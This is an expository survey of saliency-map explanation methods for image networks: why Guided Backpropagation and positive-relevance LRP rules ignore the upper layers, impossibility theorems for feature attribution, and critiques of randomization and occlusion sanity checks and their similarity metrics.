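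### The on-off pattern in deep networks

Two years before the sanity checks, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had found that the pattern of active units dominates the maps of deep networks as well. They treated the gradient, DeconvNet and a hybrid similar to Guided Backpropagation as networks that run in reverse. Such a reversed network has two inputs. One is the choice of the neuron to explain, for instance the logit for "cat". The other is a record of the forward pass, which consists of the ReLUs that were active and the winners in the max-pooling layers. (A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window.)

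Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this record fixed for a photograph and computed maps for the most active neuron in AlexNet, a random neuron, and a random positive mixture of all neurons. The maps barely differed, particularly for neurons in the deepest layers. So the maps emphasized whatever object the network had detected in the photograph, regardless of which class the user asked about.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this to a well-known fact about the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Scrambling the waves' strengths but keeping their positions (the phase) leaves the image's edges recognizable. The record of active ReLUs and pooling winners likewise contains positions and signs but no strengths. They also tried eight versions of the reversed network and found that they needed a ReLU on the backward signal to recover the edges.

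A map can be useful without explaining the choice of class. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps, together with a standard segmentation algorithm, to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the overlap with the correct outline was 57 per cent for the gradient and 56 per cent for the hybrid. DeconvNet's crisp maps reached only 48 per cent, barely better than the 46 per cent for a model-free control that used the same blob for every photograph.

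### Guided Backpropagation returns the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple random network, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters $w_1, \dots, w_N$, then ReLUs, then a fully connected layer that produces the logits. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, the logit for class $k$ is

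$$S_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j} V_{ij,k}\, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

All the filter weights and all the output weights $V$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

On the way back, every active unit returns a copy of its filter to the patch it came from, multiplied by its output weight. A filter is active on a patch only if it points in roughly the same direction, $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$. Filters that are active on the same patch have that direction in common, and their other components are random. So if one adds up enough of them, the other components cancel and the result points along the patch itself. In exact terms, the average is

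$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}\{w \cdot y > 0\}\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest.

Whether the map contains this sum depends on how the method handles negative output weights. In a two-pixel example, the patch is $y = (1, 0)$ and the filters are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Each filter occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Only the copies of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are active. Guided Backpropagation discards the copies with negative output weights and adds the rest, which gives $(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$, a multiple of the patch. The true gradient also subtracts the copies with negative weights, which gives $(0, 0)$. In a real random network, the positive and negative terms do not cancel exactly, so the gradient is noise instead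 of zero.

Nie and colleagues state both results for a sufficiently large number of filters, after rescaling the maps:

$$E_{\text{GBP}}(x) \approx x, \qquad E_{\text{grad}}(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The class $k$ does not appear on the right-hand side of either formula. Guided Backpropagation gives the same image for every class. The gradient is noise that differs between classes, because each class has its own output weights.

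Both formulas are approximations. The average above divides each patch by its own length, so the map matches the image only if all patches have about the same length. Otherwise, faint patches look stronger in the map than in the image, although the picture should stay recognizable. The covariance of the gradient's noise also depends slightly on the image, but Nie and colleagues show that this dependence is negligible for images with many pixels.

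The noise result also limits what one can conclude from the single-filter calculation. The gradient showed edges in that network, where every output weight was +1, but the edges largely cancel when there are many filters and the output weights have random signs. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that stacked convolutions might behave similarly to the single filter. This seems right for Guided Backpropagation, but it is mostly wrong for the gradient of a random network.

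### How many filters it takes

The approximation needs enough filters for the unwanted components to cancel. Nie and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of filters needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$. The bound is on the order of $p / \epsilon^2$, up to some smaller factors, where $p$ is the number of weights in one filter. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so the bound for an error of at most 0.1 is in the thousands.

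This is why local connections matter. In a fully connected network each unit is attached to the whole image, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels $p$ is about 150,000 and the bound runs to millions of units. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognizable Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave noise. When Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000, the fully connected network's map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

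DeconvNet ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass, so its map for the simple network is also noise. A max-pooling layer restores most of this information, because the backward pass sends a signal only to the unit with the largest value in each pooling window, and that unit is nearly always active. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognizable cat. The units selected by pooling don't match the active units exactly, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps.

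Nie and colleagues argue that adding more random layers makes little difference, because the signals reaching the first layer from above are still approximately independent with mean zero, and the analysis of the simple network still applies. In a random VGG-16, both Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient was noise.

### What carries over to trained networks

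The theorem covers only random weights. In a trained network, the first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out of the map. Higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the map for a trained network as partial image recovery, in which the convolutional layers determine which patches remain.

Their argument that the class still doesn't matter is weaker. They found that two randomly chosen neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 had nearly the same histogram of weights, and inferred that the backward signals from any two neurons in that layer give almost the same map. But a histogram shows only how many weights have each value, not which features they belong to, so two neurons with identical histograms could respond to quite different things. For trained networks, the claim that the class doesn't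 matter therefore has to rest on experiments.

The experiments support it. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues made maps for two random classes and measured the distance between them. In both the random and the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in contrast, reported that the gradient also seemed to change little with the chosen neuron. But they judged a few maps by eye, and two speckled maps can look alike when both are concentrated on the main object, even if their pixels differ.

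Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a kind of hat. The Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, but the gradient map changed a lot. They take this as evidence that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for the class. The evidence is weak, because the gradient can change sharply between images that look identical even when the prediction stays the same.

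Nie and colleagues' most informative experiment mixed trained and random layers in VGG-16. They first loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left every later layer random. The Guided Backpropagation map lost more of the background with each additional group of trained convolutional layers. Once the trained weights reached the start of the last group, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network, even though the layers that decide the class were random. They then randomized one layer at a time. A random first layer blurred the map, a random middle layer brought the background back, and a random layer in the last group of convolutions had little visible effect.

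This agrees with the erratum to the sanity checks and contradicts the original claim that the map never changes. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the discrepancy came from a bug in the 2018 implementation, which left the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM unchanged when early layers were random. This also confirms the reviewer's suspicion of an implementation error in Guided GradCAM.

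Guided Backpropagation is not quite an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared its maps with a simple filter that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The results looked very similar, but the filter marked every change in brightness from left to right, while Guided Backpropagation left out some of the background. What it leaves out depends on the trained convolutional layers, so the map contains some information about the model, but hardly any about why the model chose one class over another.

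### Rules that pass back only positive relevance

Sixt and colleagues found that many other modified backpropagation methods also ignore the upper layers, but for a different reason than Guided Backpropagation.

Several of these methods use the $z^+$-rule, among them a common variant of LRP called $\text{LRP}_{\alpha1\beta0}$, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation. Like the basic LRP rule, the $z^+$-rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. But it counts only positive contributions:

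$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{[a_i w_{ik}]^+}{\sum_h [a_h w_{hk}]^+} R_k$$

where $[z]^+$ means $\max(z, 0)$. For a given image, each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass multiplies it by the product of these matrices.

Such a product tends towards a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Let every layer have the matrix

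$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network has two outputs, "cat" and "dog", and two pixels. The explanation for "cat" starts with the relevance $(1, 0)$, which picks out the first column, and the explanation for "dog" starts with $(0, 1)$, which picks out the second. After one layer, the maps are $(0.7, 0.3)$ for "cat" and $(0.4, 0.6)$ for "dog", so they disagree about which pixel matters more. After four layers, they are $(0.575, 0.425)$ and $(0.567, 0.433)$, which are too similar to tell apart in a heatmap.

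The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces these columns with positive mixtures of them, which lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with each multiplication until only one direction is left. Negative entries prevent this. If the 0.4 in the example becomes −0.4, the columns of the fourth power are $(-0.066, 0.238)$ and $(-0.317, -0.145)$, which still point in very different directions.

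Once the product has the form $c\gamma^T$, with two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$, any relevance vector $v$ from the layers above gives

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the upper layers can change the map's strength or reverse its sign, but they can't change which pixels it highlights. Programs rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in strength.

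Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their neurons share no inputs. Fully connected layers satisfy the condition. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because distant positions share no inputs until the signal has spread through several layers. With 1×1 kernels, which never mix positions, each position converges separately.

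Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, and the chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After about seven layers, the columns of the product were identical up to rounding error. But the simulation treated every convolution as a 1×1 kernel, so it left out the slow spread across the image.

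### Measuring the loss in VGG-16 and ResNet-50

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. Instead of random weights, they put random relevance into a trained network. They chose a layer, replaced its relevance with a random vector $v_1$, and ran the backward pass from there. Then they did the same with a second random vector $v_2$ and computed the cosine similarity of the two results at each lower layer,

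$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, so they retain only the scale of the starting vectors. For convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position.

The experiments used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and on a six-layer network trained on small images from CIFAR-10. All the methods except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although a variant of LRP with large negative weights converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for $\text{LRP}_{\alpha1\beta0}$ differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

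The maps confirmed this. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, and found an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. For a photograph with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, $\text{LRP}_{\alpha1\beta0}$ on VGG-16 gave practically the same map for either animal. The model randomization test separated the methods into the same two groups. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map for $\text{LRP}_{\alpha1\beta0}$ and Deep Taylor Decomposition, as a rank-one matrix would. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared both the map and its negative with the original and kept the higher score.

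The proof doesn't cover all the methods that failed. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by patterns estimated from data, and Sixt and colleagues could show that it converges only through experiments using a single set of patterns. Guided Backpropagation applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. For this method, Sixt and colleagues rely on work by Nie and colleagues.

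The result does not apply to every variant of LRP. The basic rule keeps negative relevance and, like gradient times input, does not converge. Other variants mix positive and negative contributions with the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. With the common choice of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the maps still converged. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, the maps were rather noisy, and they converged less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50. Some of LRP's developers have replied that some similarity between the maps of trained and random networks is to be expected.

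DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that did not converge. It compares the network's activations for the input with those for a baseline input and passes the differences back. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa. To test whether this exchange prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive and negative relevance each had their own chain of matrices. The method then converged like the others.

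Several proposed repairs act only near the output. One uses the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers and a positive rule for the convolutions. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers changes its maps, but mostly by brightening some regions and dimming others, while the detail within each region stays the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, this combination did not solve the problem. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the small remaining differences visible, but the convolutional layers still converge.

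Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem because most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object, so nobody saw the map for a second class. They also concede that the problem may not always matter. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, simple local features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no competing object. A map that ignores the upper layers could still highlight the right tissue without explaining the prediction.

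### Limits on maps that do depend on the weights

The proofs about Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$-rule concern maps that lose information about the model's upper layers. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that maps can fail even when they depend on every layer. Their results cover every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which scores an input by how much adding it to various combinations of the other inputs changes the output on average.

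A network with a single input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline input be 0 and the actual input 2, and compare two functions that a small ReLU network can compute:

$$f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}t, \qquad g(t) = 2t - 3\,\text{ReLU}(t - 1)$$

The function $f$ rises steadily from 0 at $t = 0$ to 1 at $t = 2$. The function $g$ rises from 0 to 2 at $t = 1$, then falls to 1 at $t = 2$. Since each function has only one input, completeness fixes that input's score at $f(2) - f(0) = 1$ for $f$ and $g(2) - g(0) = 1$ for $g$. Increasing the input slightly from $t = 2$ would raise the output of $f$ but lower the output of $g$, so a user cannot tell from the score which way the output would move.

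Any rule for answering the question from the score must treat the two functions alike. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ for $f$ and $1 - q$ for $g$. These probabilities add up to 1, so a coin flip would do as well. With several inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the theorem also needs linearity. It then shows that for some questions about how a model behaves near an input, no rule based on the scores can beat random guessing in the worst case.

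Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights. Replacing either network's weights with random ones would almost certainly change the score, so the method would pass the randomization test. But changing $f$ to $g$ leaves the score the same, which is an invariance in the sense of Adebayo and colleagues, although their two tests don't include this change. That invariance rules the method out for this particular question.

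The gradient does answer the question, since it is ½ for $f$ and −1 for $g$. The theorem does not apply to it because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed on local questions where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. But it isn't better in general. If the user wants to know whether the output is higher at 2 than at the baseline, the score of 1 gives the answer, while the gradient of $g$ has the wrong sign.

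The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. In practice, this means that the model may bend many times between the baseline input and the actual one. If the user knew that the model was linear, dividing each score by the distance from the baseline input would give the exact weight. Trained networks lie somewhere between these two cases. A worst-case theorem can't show how often they behave like $g$, although Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result.

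Correlated inputs cause problems for attribution even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and presents it as bleaker than a result that needs complicated functions. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with correlated inputs no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one of its simulations, two correlated inputs had exactly the same effect on the outcome, and their order in two versions of SHAP flipped nearly half the time. A method can therefore be sensitive to the model without being useful, because the ranking changes for reasons unrelated to how much the inputs matter.

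*Sum-of-Parts* also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. That seems unfair, since they recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. They argue that once the question is precise, evaluating the model many times can do better than a complicated saliency method. In the example, one extra evaluation is enough, because at an input of 2.1, $f$ gives 1.05 and $g$ gives 0.9. An image can be changed in far more directions than a single number can, so the direct approach is practical only for someone who can specify which changes they care about.

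## Experiments on how the maps are compared

A saliency method can pass or fail the model randomization test depending on the similarity score. In the 2018 experiments, Integrated Gradients failed by one score and passed by another on the same maps. Later researchers studied what raises or lowers these scores apart from the network's weights.

### Black pixels and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About* to the workshop paper that had started the debate. Both had helped develop Integrated Gradients, and they discussed only that method, on MNIST digits. The workshop paper had reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between the maps of a trained network and those of a randomized one. Sundararajan and Taly attributed this high correlation to including the black pixels in the comparison and ignoring the signs of the map values.

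With a black baseline input, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels. For example, if eight of an image's ten pixels are black and two maps rank the other two in opposite order, the maps disagree about the only pixels that the network could affect. Their Spearman correlation is still 0.975, because the eight zeros tie for the lowest rank in both maps.

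For large maps, there is a simple formula. If $z$ is the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and $r$ is the rank correlation of the absolute scores among the remaining pixels, the overall correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3z + r(1-z)^2}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

If half the pixels are zero and the others are unrelated ($r = 0$), the correlation is 0.86. If 80 per cent are zero, it is 0.98. The first figure fits a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, who got more than 0.8 for random positive vectors.

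Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. Averaged over 50 digits, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. It stayed above zero because both maps are still multiplied by the digit's brightness. To find out how low the correlation could go, they multiplied the digits by random vectors, and the products had an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. In a signed ranking, the black pixels' zero scores lie between the negative and positive scores, where they add little to the correlation.

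| What enters the rank correlation | Trained against randomized network | Two random vectors times the same digit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | nearly 1 | about 0.99 |
| Absolute scores, non-black pixels | about 0.4 | 0.424 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0 | 0 |

The 0.99 comes from the formula with $r = 0.424$, and the 0 below it comes from the random signs. In every row, the randomized network's map differs from the trained network's map about as much as random numbers would. A correlation of 0.4 looks suspicious against a chance level of 0, but not against one of 0.424. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their scores against unrelated noise, which is the wrong comparison for a method that multiplies by the input.

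In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues justified the rank correlation by saying that a map is mainly used to rank the parts of the input. In the NeurIPS paper, which also reports the signed correlation, they argued that people look at pictures and can easily miss a change of sign.

Sundararajan and Taly blame the way the maps are displayed for this. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as the network became random. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while those of the randomized networks looked disjointed. The display also hides the size of the scores. Their sum approaches zero as the network loses its learned weights, but the software stretches each map to the full range of brightness, so a map with almost no attribution looks as strong as any other.

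Both sides accept that the signs change, but they differ on how much of this change a viewer would notice in a better picture. Neither side tested this. Sundararajan and Taly call for more work on visualization and don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

Black pixels matter much less in photographs, where few pixels exactly match the baseline input. But shared zeros still distort comparisons in other fields. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the randomization test to a graph-based model of the Earth system, in which each output depends on a small region, so most scores are almost zero. It uses the Pearson correlation because these entries would raise the Spearman correlation "in a meaningless way". However, a few very large scores can dominate the Pearson correlation. The choice of correlation also affects how quickly a map seems to change. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*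 (2025), randomizing the final linear layer lowered the rank correlation more than the Pearson correlation.

### Why noisy maps score well

Shared zeros make maps look too similar, while noise makes them look too different. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved the effect of noise for SSIM in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of these researchers had helped develop LRP, which tends to do badly in the randomization test.

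Their proof concerns the part of SSIM that contains the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two maps within a window:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

If the covariance can't be negative, this fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, and the absolute value of SSIM is then at most $C_2 / (\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)$. For scores between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009, so if both maps have a variance of 0.04 within the window, this bound is about 0.011. Two maps of independent random numbers have zero covariance on average, so under these conditions no saliency method can do better in the test than a random number generator that doesn't use the network. A slightly negative covariance could bring SSIM even closer to zero, but random numbers would still score very well.

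Binder and colleagues proved the same for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps. For the squared difference, they first divided each map by its root mean square. Uncorrelated maps with a mean of zero then have a mean squared difference of 2, the maximum when the covariance isn't negative. On real networks, the values for the gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to 2, which Binder and colleagues consider a possible sign of noise. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise. But a method whose maps changed completely for good reasons would also score 2, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

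Noise can lower the correlation between two maps even when the underlying picture is the same. Suppose a method gives the same picture for a trained and a random network, but adds independent noise to each map with four times the variance of the picture. The correlation between the two maps is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. A second method that gives the same picture without noise has a correlation of 1. The first method looks far more sensitive to the weights, although neither method's underlying picture changes between the networks.

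The theorem undermines the use of the test to rank methods. If the gradient has a lower SSIM than LRP, it may be more sensitive to the weights or merely noisier. Methods that fail because their maps stay the same still fail, since noise can lower a similarity score but can't explain why Guided Backpropagation gives identical maps after the last layer is replaced.

Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect on the map. In the 2023 conference version, they warn more mildly against making the test a primary criterion for choosing a method. The advice seems right, but a yes-or-no test is very easy to pass, because almost any map changes a little when all the weights do. Nobody has established how much change is enough.

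The scaling of the maps can also affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, so its most extreme pixel determined the scale. In a noisy map, that pixel's value is largely random, and Binder and colleagues argue that this adds variance to the comparison. They instead divided each map by its root mean square, which depends on all the pixels.

Researchers have not settled on a better similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, but keeps the Spearman correlation, although the same proof applies to it. It also reports HOG similarity, which remained at about 0.86 for LIME and KernelSHAP after full randomization, while their Spearman correlation was low. Both methods divide the image into patches along its contours and give each patch one score, so the patch outlines stay the same when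 the scores change.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested several distance measures by adding more and more noise to an image. All of them increased with the noise, as they should, but SSIM and the Euclidean distance varied more. Partly for this reason, the thesis follows earlier work in using the absolute value of the Spearman correlation. Different measures can also contradict each other. For one method in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163.

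### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues had set out to explain why methods that did badly in the randomization test did well in an occlusion test. The occlusion test keeps the network as it is and changes the image. If a map is faithful, hiding the highest-scoring regions should quickly lower the network's confidence in its prediction.

They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three trained networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they took the 30 squares with the highest average score, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replaced them one after another with the same squares from a blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring removes texture but preserves the colours, so the altered image stays closer to a real photograph than one with grey or random patches.

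Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomization test on the same networks. Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to noise and partly to the randomization, which leaves much of the network's behaviour intact as long as the lower layers keep their trained weights.

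Both results could be correct. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring it will lower the network's confidence in almost any correct prediction. A map that locates the object can therefore do well in the occlusion test even if it doesn't show why the network chose "junco" over another bird. Guided Backpropagation seems to produce such maps, since its output depends on the lower layers but hardly on the class.

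The occlusion test may also favor Guided Backpropagation because blurring barely changes a patch of clear sky but greatly changes feathers, which gives an advantage to maps that highlight fine detail. An edge filter would have shown how large this advantage is, but Binder and colleagues did not include one. They concede that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, because it produces implausible images and the measurements depend on how a region is hidden.

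### How far to trust occlusion tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, included an edge filter when they examined tests of this kind. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86 per cent accuracy. On all 10,000 test images, they compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition, a version of SHAP, and a Sobel filter.

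Their main measure was the average drop in the network's confidence as they altered up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels. With $f(x^{(k)})$ for the confidence after $k$ pixels and $L$ for the number of steps, it is

$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

averaged over all images. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the result is $(0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3$. Altering the highest-scoring pixels first should give a large value, and altering the lowest-scoring pixels first should give a small one.

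The ranking of the methods depended on the replacement colour. When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked best with the dataset's mean colour, and SHAP ranked best with a random colour. Replacing the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the order, with the Sobel filter and Deep Taylor Decomposition best and gradient times input last. The Sobel filter, which does not use the network, therefore did better than most of the saliency methods in a test of faithfulness.

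Tomsett and colleagues explain this by noting that an edge filter gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and changing these areas does little harm to the network's performance. When the highest-scoring pixels are changed first, recolouring the pixels along an edge with the mean colour alters the edge's contrast without removing it, so maps that highlight edges do badly. The Sobel filter's poor result in this order therefore doesn't help much in judging the experiment by Binder and colleagues, who also started with the highest scores but blurred whole squares.

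Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the methods ranked in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge filter, which usually ranked near the top or the bottom.

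Some of this disagreement may be real, because one method may work better for frogs and another for ships. But that doesn't explain why different measures of the same property hardly agree. Tomsett and colleagues also correlated each pixel's score with the drop in confidence when that pixel alone changed. For every method, this measure correlated slightly negatively with the one that starts from the lowest-scoring pixels. They studied a single network and present their results as a warning about what can go wrong, not as a general estimate.

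Another objection is that the shape of the hidden area can influence the network. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a picture of a bird that their network recognized with a probability of at least 0.99, while giving "frog" at most 0.00001. They then searched for a ranking of the pixels that would support "frog", kept varying numbers of the top pixels and turned the rest grey. The probability of "frog" now averaged 0.71. By the usual standard, the map was an excellent explanation for "frog", although the network had not predicted "frog" for the full picture.

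Gupta and colleagues conclude that a saliency method should produce maps for all labels, and that these maps should justify a label only as strongly as the network supports it. Checking this would be informative for Guided Backpropagation, which gives nearly the same map for every class. Binder and colleagues' test covers only the predicted class. Its results conflict with those of the randomization test, which is a good reason not to rank methods by either test alone, but weak evidence that Guided Backpropagation explains the choice of class.

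### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomization test with two proposals. They had already presented both in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The proposals' names use the abbreviation MPRT, for "model parameter randomisation test".

Smooth MPRT removes some of the noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise $g_i$ to the image $N$ times, averages the resulting maps for the trained network $M$ and for the randomized network $T(M)$, and computes the similarity of the two averages:

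$$\text{similarity}\Big( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_M(x+g_i),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_{T(M)}(x+g_i) \Big)$$

In the simple model with four times as much noise as picture, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.2 to $1/(1 + 4/50) = 0.93$. The test would then show that the method is insensitive to the weights.

On real networks the effect was much smaller. Hedström and colleagues tested seven methods on ImageNet and found that results changed little beyond $N = 50$. The SSIM of the gradient-based methods rose strongly, so they looked less sensitive to the weights, while Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule hardly changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These experiments randomized the layers from the bottom up, which also affects the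 scores.

Noise did improve the results of gradient-based methods, which supports Binder and colleagues. But the change was small, which suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods, unless much of the noise survived the averaging. A more basic problem for a user who wants to know whether to trust the gradient is that Smooth MPRT tests a different method, because the average of many noisy gradients is SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing the noise can bias the result, since noisiness is arguably a property of the method.

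### Entropy as a yardstick

Efficient MPRT does away with the similarity score. It compares how complex the map is before and after randomization of the entire network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(E_{T(M)}(x)) - \xi(E_M(x))}{\xi(E_M(x))}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram that sorts the map's scores into $B$ bins (100 in these experiments), and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. If three quarters of a trained network's scores fall into one bin and the rest into another, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If randomization then spreads the scores evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 2 bits and $q = (2 - 0.81)/0.81 \approx 1.47$. Hedström and colleagues reason that a fully random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map should become more complex. A positive $q$ therefore counts in a method's favour.

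Random scores are about equally complex before and after randomization, so their $q$ is near zero, whereas they would get the best result under SSIM. The test also takes little compute, because it needs only two maps per image.

Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten saliency methods and to random scores, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the small network LeNet on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 recommendation. Random scores ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the ε-rule did slightly worse.

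Entropy is probably not a better measure of sensitivity to the weights, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomization moved every highlight from the bird to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, the map would mean something different but $q$ would be 0. A map could also keep its highlights in the same places and get a positive $q$ only because its scores became more spread out.

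The result also depends on the entropy of the original map. With 100 bins, the entropy cannot exceed $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ (in natural logarithms). A map that starts at 4.0 can reach a $q$ of at most 0.15, while a map that starts at 2.0 can reach 1.3. A method with noisy maps therefore scores low even if its maps change completely. This corrects the advantage that noise has under SSIM, but it introduces a bias against noisy maps.

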